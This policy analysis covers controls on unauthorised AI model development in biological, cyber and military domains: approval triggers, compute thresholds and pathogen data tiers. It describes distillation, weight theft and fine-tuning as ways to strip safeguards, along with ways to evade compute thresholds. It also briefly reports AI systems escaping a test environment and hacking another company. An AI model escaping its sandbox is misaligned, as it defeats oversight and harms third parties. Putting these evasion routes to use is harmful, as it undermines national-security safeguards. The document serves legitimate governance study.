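# Safeguards against unauthorised AI model development in sensitive national security domains

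## What unauthorised development means

Unauthorised development of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means training or adapting it without permission that is required by law, a contract or an institution's rules, or that would be required under a proposed rule. It matters most in sensitive domains, where a capable model could cause grave harm to national security: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and military or intelligence work. Governments, companies and laboratories can try to prevent it by limiting access to certain data, chips and existing models, requiring approval for some projects, and detecting and punishing people who proceed without approval.

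In many cases, developers do not yet need permission to train a model. The United States has no general requirement to get approval before training, so much of the subject consists of export law, contracts, secrecy rules and proposals that no legislature has passed. Development that one government has approved may also depend on a breach of another's rules. For example, a Chinese military laboratory that trains a model on restricted American chips may have every approval Beijing requires and still depend on a breach of American export controls.

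### The sensitive domains

In biology, a dangerous model would help someone choose, alter or produce a pathogen. In chemistry, it would help them find or make a toxic compound. A nuclear or radiological model would help them design a device or search for material. A cyber model would find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. A military or intelligence model would sift surveillance data, pick out targets or steer drones.

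The evidence for these dangers is strong for cyber operations and mixed for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe a randomised trial of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' laboratory work. They also describe a 2026 study in which novices with such help were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. According to one later analysis, trials of this sort understate the risk.

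Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have neglected existing military uses of AI, such as surveillance and targeting, while the debate has focused on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction.

### How a model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training software sets the weights by feeding the model examples, measuring its mistakes and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model or train it further.

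Developers need data, computing power, algorithms and people to build an AI model. They first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which is the expensive stage. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers refine the general model for particular uses, with less computing power and a lot of human labour.

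Guarding algorithms is of little use because the basic methods have been public for decades, and skilled people can change employers. The practical things to control are therefore data, computing power and finished models. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that data is the distinctive part of an AI system and that the software and hardware are familiar components.

Most of these figures describe general-purpose models. Biological AI models, which learn mainly from genetic or protein sequences, can be much smaller projects, and many more people build them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced tools closely, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Controls designed around a handful of large companies would miss most of this field.

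### Four routes to a dangerous model

Training from scratch gives a developer full control over what goes into the model. It is also by far the most expensive way to build a general-purpose system, and the hardest to hide.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which spares the builder most of the cost of training a model from scratch. Outsiders can fine-tune open-weight models because anyone can download the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and their makers cannot recall them. Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard, as it did with Evo 2, a model of DNA. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, which contained about nine trillion DNA base pairs. Chan and colleagues report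 that other researchers then fine-tuned the model on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest version of the missing ability. The result was still a long way from a weapon. Redirecting a model can be even quicker. Within hours, researchers got a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

In distillation, a builder trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The builder needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights, and some researchers have managed with as few as 1,000 answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for one such exercise by the Chinese company DeepSeek, excluding the student's pre-training. Such low figures call for caution. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call DeepSeek's published training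 cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the data the company extracted from American models.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling other companies' models in breach of their terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The agencies' advisory names three more Chinese companies. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that Moonshot denies building its Kimi K3 model by distillation and that China rejects the American accusations.

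Distillation requires an existing teacher model, so it spreads existing capabilities and does not by itself advance the frontier. The safety problem is that the teacher's safeguards may not carry over. Anthropic expects that illicitly distilled models will mostly lack them. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but the reasoning is sound: someone copying a model's coding skill has no particular reason to copy its refusals.

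A hacker or an employee who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that thieves could then fine-tune the model to remove its safety measures, outside the developer's control. This fine-tuning counts as development, although strictly speaking the theft itself does not.

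### Five kinds of builder

A company that skips a required step is the builder best able to train from scratch, since it already has the money and the chips. Its likely motive is speed. Existing rules still require fairly little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is more detailed but binds only the companies that sign it. Companies must plan and report under these rules but don't need a licence, so the step a company skips may well be one it set for itself.

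An academic group unaware of the risk would most likely fine-tune an open biological model or train a small one from scratch. A team that wanted better vaccine predictions could follow the same steps as the researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2. It might lack approval from a university biosafety review or the consent of whoever supplied the data. Such ignorance is understandable because, according to Chan and colleagues, developers and policymakers have not drawn clear, consistent boundaries around the riskiest capabilities. The group would probably comply if told the rule.

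A foreign state can use any of the four routes, and China's is the best-documented case. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. American law bars the export of these chips to China without a licence. The PLA had earlier sought 10 million core-hours of rented supercomputing from a supplier able to provide Nvidia chips. It also asked for DeepSeek-based systems for drone control, cyber attack training and propaganda.

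Two further reviews of procurement records show how Chinese organisations obtain the chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) used more than 3,800 records to trace a network of 374 companies, military units and universities. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in under seven months.

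These orders are small. Sixteen or 56 chips could not train a leading model from scratch, but they are enough to adapt and run one, which seems to be what the PLA does. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's commercial laboratories, not its government, build the country's most capable models, which the military then adopts. They concede that a request is weak evidence of how much American hardware the PLA uses, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the PLA cannot rely on that hardware.

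Chinese military researchers also distil models. The Reuters investigation covered more than 80 papers and patents, including one from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit whose researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They still had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model to run inside military networks.

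A government office or contractor that exceeds its authority would usually do so by fine-tuning an existing model. Khlaaf and colleagues describe commercial laboratories working with armed forces to adapt general models using military data. With the right approvals, this is ordinary procurement. It becomes unauthorised when an office trains a model on records it is not permitted to use for that purpose, or when a contractor reuses a client's data outside the contract. Outsiders would struggle to find out how often this happens because much of the work is secret. Personal data makes the boundary harder to draw, because the records advertisers use can also be used in a targeting system.

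A group that intends harm has the fewest resources and will not apply for approval. It would first try fine-tuning an open-weight model. Distillation is also within its means, but a closed teacher model with working safeguards should refuse the questions the group most needs answered. Theft becomes realistic if the group has an insider. Chan and colleagues distinguish lone actors, who gain information but still lack practical skill, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment. They treat insiders as a separate danger because insiders can get round verification and monitoring. An approval rule affects a group that intends harm only indirectly, through the suppliers of data, chips and models who obey the rule.

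### Development, internal use and release

Development covers training and adapting a model. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using it. Release comes when outsiders get access, through a service the developer runs or by downloading the weights. Months can pass between the end of training and release. OpenAI's GPT-4 spent about six months in internal use and testing. Delaney and colleagues record that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities for cyber attack, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones.

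The line between the stages is not always clear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a company might label an internal system "research", which regulation exempts, while its staff rely on it for everyday operations.

A model can do damage well before release. Developers keep versions without the usual safeguards for testing, and staff may have access to them. An employee could misuse such a version or pass its weights to a foreign government. Testing also carries some risk. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is any easier to steal than a public one with closed weights, and it may be harder. The America First Policy Institute is more worried about the consequences, because whoever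 stole an undisclosed model would have better tools than the people defending American infrastructure. Both can be right, since theft of an internal model could be no more likely but do more harm.

Government review in the United States mostly comes late in this sequence. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement in which officials can test certain models for up to 30 days before a developer shares them with other trusted partners, but training is over by then. This timing is a particular problem for open-weight models because, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers cannot revise their training-time decisions once the weights are public.

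The drawback of acting earlier is that reviewers have no model to test before training. Early controls therefore have to rely on inputs such as the plan, the data set and the chip order, even though new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably.

### Where each route is open to control

| Route | Data | Computing power | Existing models | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Useful where the builder needs rare data, as in biology; weak for ordinary web text | Strong for large general models; weak for small biological ones | Little to control | Can apply before the run begins |
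| Fine-tuning | Useful if the special data set is hard to get | Weak, since few chips are enough | Strong while weights stay closed; lost once they are public | Hard to enforce on small, private projects |
| Distillation | The teacher's answers are the data | Partial, since the student still needs chips | Strong, because the teacher's owner controls accounts | Rests mainly on terms of use |
| Theft of weights | Matters only if the thief adapts the model | Partial, since the thief needs chips to run it | Strong, through security at the developer | Thieves ignore it, but a permit could oblige developers to guard weights |

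## Rules for deciding which projects need approval

A rule that requires approval needs a trigger, which is the test for deciding which projects the rule covers. The five main candidates are training compute, measured capability, the type of training data, the intended use or user, and a published list of model types. Governments have tried most of these, but mainly to decide who must report to officials or run safety tests. Approval is more demanding because the trigger must classify a project before training starts, and each mistake either delays a harmless project or lets a dangerous one proceed.

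| Trigger | What it measures | When the answer is available | Who can check it | What it misses | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total arithmetic, in FLOP | Before training as an estimate, afterwards as a count | The developer; a cloud provider, for large runs | Fine-tuned and distilled models; efficient new methods | Large models with no dangerous skill |
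| Measured capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Late in training or afterwards | The developer; outside testers with access to the model | Skills that nobody tests for or that later training adds | Models that score well but add little danger in practice |
| Type of training data | Presence or share of risky data | Before training | Whoever supplies the data; an auditor who can see the data set | Skills that come from ordinary data | Medical and defensive research on the same data |
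| Intended use or user | Stated purpose; identity of the builder | Before training | Funders, customers and suppliers | Lies, changes of plan, general-purpose models | Legitimate work by people in a suspect group |
| Published list | Whether a project fits a description | Before training | The developer, a university's reviewers or a regulator | New types of model; general-purpose models | Harmless models of a listed type |

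### Training compute

Compute is the most popular trigger because a developer can estimate it from the project plan. The usual formula is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one letter of DNA. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which makes six. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls this the standard formula, and *C3P* (2026), a study of models of bacterial gene regulation, applies it to genome models. It is a rule of thumb for a single training run and leaves out failed runs and experiments.

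The United States set its best-known thresholds in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if they used "primarily biological sequence data". The order covered planned training as well as finished models, and it applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model. It gave officials no power to refuse permission. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

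The European Union's threshold is lower and still in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* that the developer must then carry out safety evaluations, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 bill in Congress, uses the same number. A proposed international agreement that Rahman describes has the strictest thresholds. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, and monitor training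 runs from 10²² FLOP upwards.

### Three worked cases

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. For OpenAI's GPT-5, a frontier model from 2025, Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the research group Epoch AI. Both models are well above the European threshold but below the general American one, so the 2023 order would not have covered either on compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that pace, a frontier model trained four months after GPT-5 would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and the order would have covered it.

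*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a DNA model in two sizes. The larger has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 22 times the biological threshold of the 2023 order but only a forty-fifth of the general one. The smaller has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.008 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 1% over the biological threshold, and the formula is far less accurate than that, so a developer could honestly have put the model on either side of the threshold.

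Neither version reaches the European threshold, and the rules might not apply to a genome model of any size, because it generates DNA rather than text, images or video. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

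In the last case, someone fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. This takes 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 2,400 times below the biological threshold, the lowest of the three.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | US biological threshold, 10²³ (revoked) | EU presumption, 10²⁵ | US general threshold, 10²⁶ (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Does not apply | Over by 3.8× | Under by 2.6× |
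| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Does not apply | Over by 6.6× | Under by 1.5× |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Over by 22× | Under by 4.5× | Under by 45× |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²³ | On the line | Under by 100× | Under by 1,000× |
| Fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Under by 2,400× | Under by 240,000× | Under by 2.4 million× |

The European Union has a separate test for people who modify models. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on more than 800 billion more, and the fine-tune in this example uses 1 billion. A regulator could instead count the original model's training compute towards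 the total, since the new model inherits its benefits. Every trivial adaptation of a large model would then need approval, while adaptations of small models would still not need it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the American, European and British arrangements all depend on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators are drawn to compute and model size because they are easy to define and measure, although both are often poor proxies for harm.

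### Measured capability

Testing a model for dangerous skills gets much closer to what a government wants to know, but it can't happen until there is a model to test. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview internally, it was most concerned by the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks and join them into complete chains. By then, a thief could have stolen the model's weights.

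Outside experts can run such tests too. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. But the institute's tests also require a trained model, as does the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which applies at the release stage.

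Developers can test the intermediate versions of a model that they save during training, so a capability trigger could stop a run partway through. However, a model that is below the trigger at that stage may cross it later. De Mooy points out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can change a model's capabilities using little extra compute.

Benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that an evaluator of a system built for one task knows the task and can compare the system's answers with the right ones, whereas a general-purpose model's benchmark results often have only a tenuous link to its performance on real tasks. People already disagree about what cyber benchmark results mean. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on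 a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, since attackers may need time and safeguards may have helped, but it shows that a high score alone cannot establish how much a model adds to the danger.

The 2023 order faced the timing problem because it defined the models of concern by their abilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Until officials could write better technical conditions, the duty to report depended on the compute thresholds.

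### Type of training data

A data trigger can apply before training starts, because a developer has to choose the data first. In biology, there is good evidence that leaving out one category of data can weaken a dangerous capability. Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on the kinds of virus they had excluded from its training data. It predicted the genomes of these viruses badly, and its scores for proteins from viruses that infect humans did not correlate with how well those proteins work.

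The 2023 order's phrase "primarily biological sequence data" describes the bulk of a data set, but the danger may lie in a tiny part of it. Evo 2 falls within the phrase even though its developers removed the viruses of most concern from its training data. But if someone took a general language model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens of text and fine-tuned it on 1 billion tokens of pathogen DNA, the DNA would make up only about 0.04% of the training data, so the model would fall outside the phrase. A rule triggered by the presence of particular data would handle both cases better. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels take this approach by tying access limits to the type of pathogen data.

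Nuclear weapons information is the simpler case, because American law already treats it as classified from its creation. Military and intelligence models are much harder. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the 2023 compute thresholds in effect exempted existing military uses, and that a model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one. They propose restricting data that supports military functions such as surveillance and command, and treating personal data as sensitive. Commercial models have already been trained on huge amounts of personal data, so an approval rule that broad would cover nearly all of them. Khlaaf and colleagues accept this and want policymakers to consider removing personal data from these models' training, which goes much further than requiring approval.

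### Why cyber is different

Triggers tied to a sensitive domain may miss dangerous cyber projects, because these may look no different from harmless ones at the start. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously.

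This makes sense, since a program that can follow code closely enough to repair a flaw has most of the skill needed to exploit one. A reviewer who inspected the training data would have found ordinary software, and the developer could truthfully have said that the purpose was a better coding assistant. A published list could have caught the project only by including general coding models, which would cover nearly every leading developer.

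The same difficulty arose with the 2023 order, which was meant to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until officials wrote a better test, the order identified such models by a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the use of a very large computing cluster, neither of which concerns cyber operations.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, suggests that targeted reinforcement learning contributed more to Mythos's skills than general scaling did. This is a guess, and it conflicts with the DeepLearning.AI account. If it is right, a trigger could cover training tasks as well as training data, since a developer knows when it is rewarding a model for breaking into systems. Such a rule would be worth having for deliberate cyber projects, but it would miss a model that picked up the skill from ordinary programming,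 and reviewers would have to distinguish exercises in attacking software from exercises in securing it.

### Intended use, users and lists

Purpose can be known earlier than any other trigger, but it is also the easiest to lie about. A funder or customer can check what a project is for, at least on paper, and ordinary contracts already record it. This trigger suits a defence contractor or a university group with a grant. It is of little use for general-purpose models because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a model's makers may not know how or why others will later fine-tune it.

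Wang and colleagues nonetheless favour regulating AI by its uses and effects, and only sparingly by its technical features. Their argument is persuasive for products such as hiring tools, where the harm happens in use and existing law covers the sector. It is less helpful for a model that could assist a weapons programme, because copies of the weights may be impossible to retrieve by the time anyone sees the harmful use.

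Approval rules can be triggered by who the user is, which is easier to verify than what they intend. The Chinese military laboratory that sought sixteen Nvidia chips to run open-weight models would never have come near a compute threshold, but a supplier that asked who the customer was might have noticed the problem. However, a user-based trigger can unfairly cover a legitimate project because of the builder's nationality or employer.

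A published list would name the types of model that need approval, such as models that design the genomes of viruses able to infect humans. The United States took a step towards such a list in the 2023 order, which told the Department of Homeland Security to assess which types of model might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks and to recommend ways of overseeing their training. The survey of 57 advanced biological tools described earlier would be a reasonable starting point. A list would help the well-meaning academic group most, because its members could recognise their own project on it and ask for approval. But someone would have to keep revising the list, and builders could describe a project so that it falls just outside a category.

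De Mooy cites export rules as a precedent for publishing the test while keeping some of the assessment secret. For decades, these rules have openly stated encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures so that companies could work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Her proposals concern review before release, but she also wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether review will apply. That kind of predictability is essential if developers need approval before training.

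### How compute thresholds erode

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as the technology changes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than 10²³ in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in about twenty months at the faster one. With a range this wide, regulators would have very little basis for scheduling updates to a threshold.

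Meanwhile, leading developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. The threshold can therefore become too strict for some models and too loose for others.

Some builders can get below a threshold using known methods. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the finished model answers questions. Ansari illustrates the last method with a capability that might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training, instead of 10²⁶, if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. No current threshold counts the extra compute used after training.

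Rahman finds that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold by splitting one run across many clusters, each too small to require registration under any proposed rule. This finding about distributed training comes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond the largest published distributed run, and Rahman concedes that the extra cost makes the approach unattractive today. He expects such runs to become detectable again with a registry of chips, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and protection for whistleblowers.

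The most obvious response is to lower the limits. Barnett would reduce the training threshold as methods improve and, if necessary, the size of cluster that can go unmonitored. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that inspectors could still monitor declared sites and track new chips under a lower limit, although at greater expense. Finding hidden existing chips would become intractable, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more places to search.

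No workable compute limit would cover the fine-tune in the third case. By Rahman's figures for Nvidia's H100, one chip could do the 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations in about twelve hours at full speed, and perhaps a day or two in practice. A limit that low would apply to anyone with one good chip. Barnett also considers restricting research into more efficient methods, and thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Such restrictions would slow the efficiency gains that erode compute limits, but they would put ordinary computer science under government control.

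### Combining triggers

The more promising reply is to use several triggers together. Ansari would keep compute as a preliminary screen, and De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". She would add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on later training, and authority to update the criteria. The European Union already combines triggers in a modest way. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that, besides the 10²⁵ presumption, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of parameters and the size of its data set. This gives most developers a numerical threshold they can plan around and lets officials deal with exceptions.

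An approval rule would have to use different criteria at different stages. Compute, data, identity and a list are all available before training, so they could determine who must apply. Approval could then require the developer to test saved versions of the model for capability at agreed points and stop if a result is bad. This is probably the best available option for cyber, where the signs available before training are so unreliable, but it would miss a small model that gained the skill with little compute.

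Whether a rule joins its triggers with "and" or "or" affects which projects need approval. The 2023 biological threshold required both biological data and 10²³ FLOP, so it exempted small projects, but it would also have missed a model fine-tuned on data about dangerous viruses. Dropping the compute condition for the most dangerous pathogen data would bring that model under the rule, along with a small academic group using the same data to work on a vaccine.

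## Controlling biological training data

Controls on training data work only if someone can withhold the data. This is often possible in biology, because a laboratory has to produce pathogen data before anyone can train a model on it. The most detailed plan for such controls is the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework, a 2026 proposal to restrict access to each type of data according to how much it could contribute to a dangerous model.

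### Why data is the scarce input

Restricting computing power or code is a poor way to stop a biological AI project. Many of the models are small, and 82.5% of the 57 advanced tools in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite had at least one open-source component. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent. If the code is public and the model needs little computing power, the training data is the only one of the three that can still be controlled.

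Public databases hold billions of protein sequences, each a string of letters that stand for the protein's building blocks. But a sequence alone does not show how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes its host or whether the immune system still recognises it. Researchers have to measure these traits in the laboratory, which takes money and skill. According to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a shortage of such measurements, known as functional data, is holding back more capable models, whereas efforts to collect sequences and structures have gone well.

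Biological AI tools will probably keep learning from large data sets, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A blog summary of that report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), calls data the leading indicator of new capabilities. If that is right, a large new collection of measurements on a virus would be an early sign of what the next models could do.

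Biological models also lack a safeguard used in chatbots, which developers can train to refuse dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues note that a model of DNA or proteins cannot recognise its user's intent or refuse a request. Controls therefore have to be applied outside the model.

Developers currently decide for themselves which data to leave out of training. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that they have no expert guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess and exclude viruses. She thinks legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

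### What happens when developers leave data out

These voluntary exclusions provide some evidence about whether restricting data would work. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein-design model, ESM3, through an online service and lets researchers download a smaller version. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). The company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents from the training data for the smaller version, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but little worse on other proteins.

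Evo 2 produced only random DNA when users asked it to write genomes for the viruses its developers had left out of its training data, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Nobody trained a second Evo 2 with those viruses included, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance came from leaving them out. Some of it may reflect how hard viruses are to model.

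O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made the missing comparison for language models by training several from scratch that differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more terms from a list of biological keywords. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. A less strict version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage more closely, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

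O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. The biology tests measure recall of facts, which is a long way from being able to make a weapon.

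In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a similar comparison for protein models. Two of the team had also worked on the BDL proposal and so had an interest in the result, but the study was well designed. The team trained ESM-2-type models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on versions with different sets of viral proteins removed. In one test, each model ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the team calculated the correlation between this ranking and the one from laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

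Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation for viruses by 0.068 in the model with 650 million parameters and by 0.124 in the largest model, but had no significant effect in the smaller models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it, while the correlation for other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases. At these sizes, increasing the number of parameters mostly did not make up for the missing data, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened.

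However, most of the average drop comes from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the drop was 0.342 over six sets of measurements. For the influenza family, it was only 0.018 over nine sets. In a related test, the models lost most on the families they had previously handled best, so a small drop may only mean that a model was already poor at that family. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once and used a single architecture. They also stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

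The results support narrow restrictions over broad ones. In the model with 650 million parameters, removing 4.8% of the data instead of 0.11% (42 times as many proteins) made the loss of skill only about 1.6 times as large. The loss also stayed largely within the removed virus families.

Later training or prompting can restore some of what a developer removed, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

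### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The BDL proposal came out of a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed an appeal to keep AI from being used for biological weapons, including by controlling access to data. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) supports only the claim that the framework builds on the appeal and that four of the paper's twelve authors had joined it.

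That article, in *Science*, argues in general terms for restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal, which sorts data into tiers by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Tier | What a model could learn | Access rule | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
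| BDL-0 | Anything outside the higher tiers, which covers most biological data | No restriction | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for odd behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new hosts, survive in the environment and avoid detection | Accredited identity | As above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
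| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness and resist immunity or medicines | Approval of the use | As above, plus a trusted research environment and decoy records |
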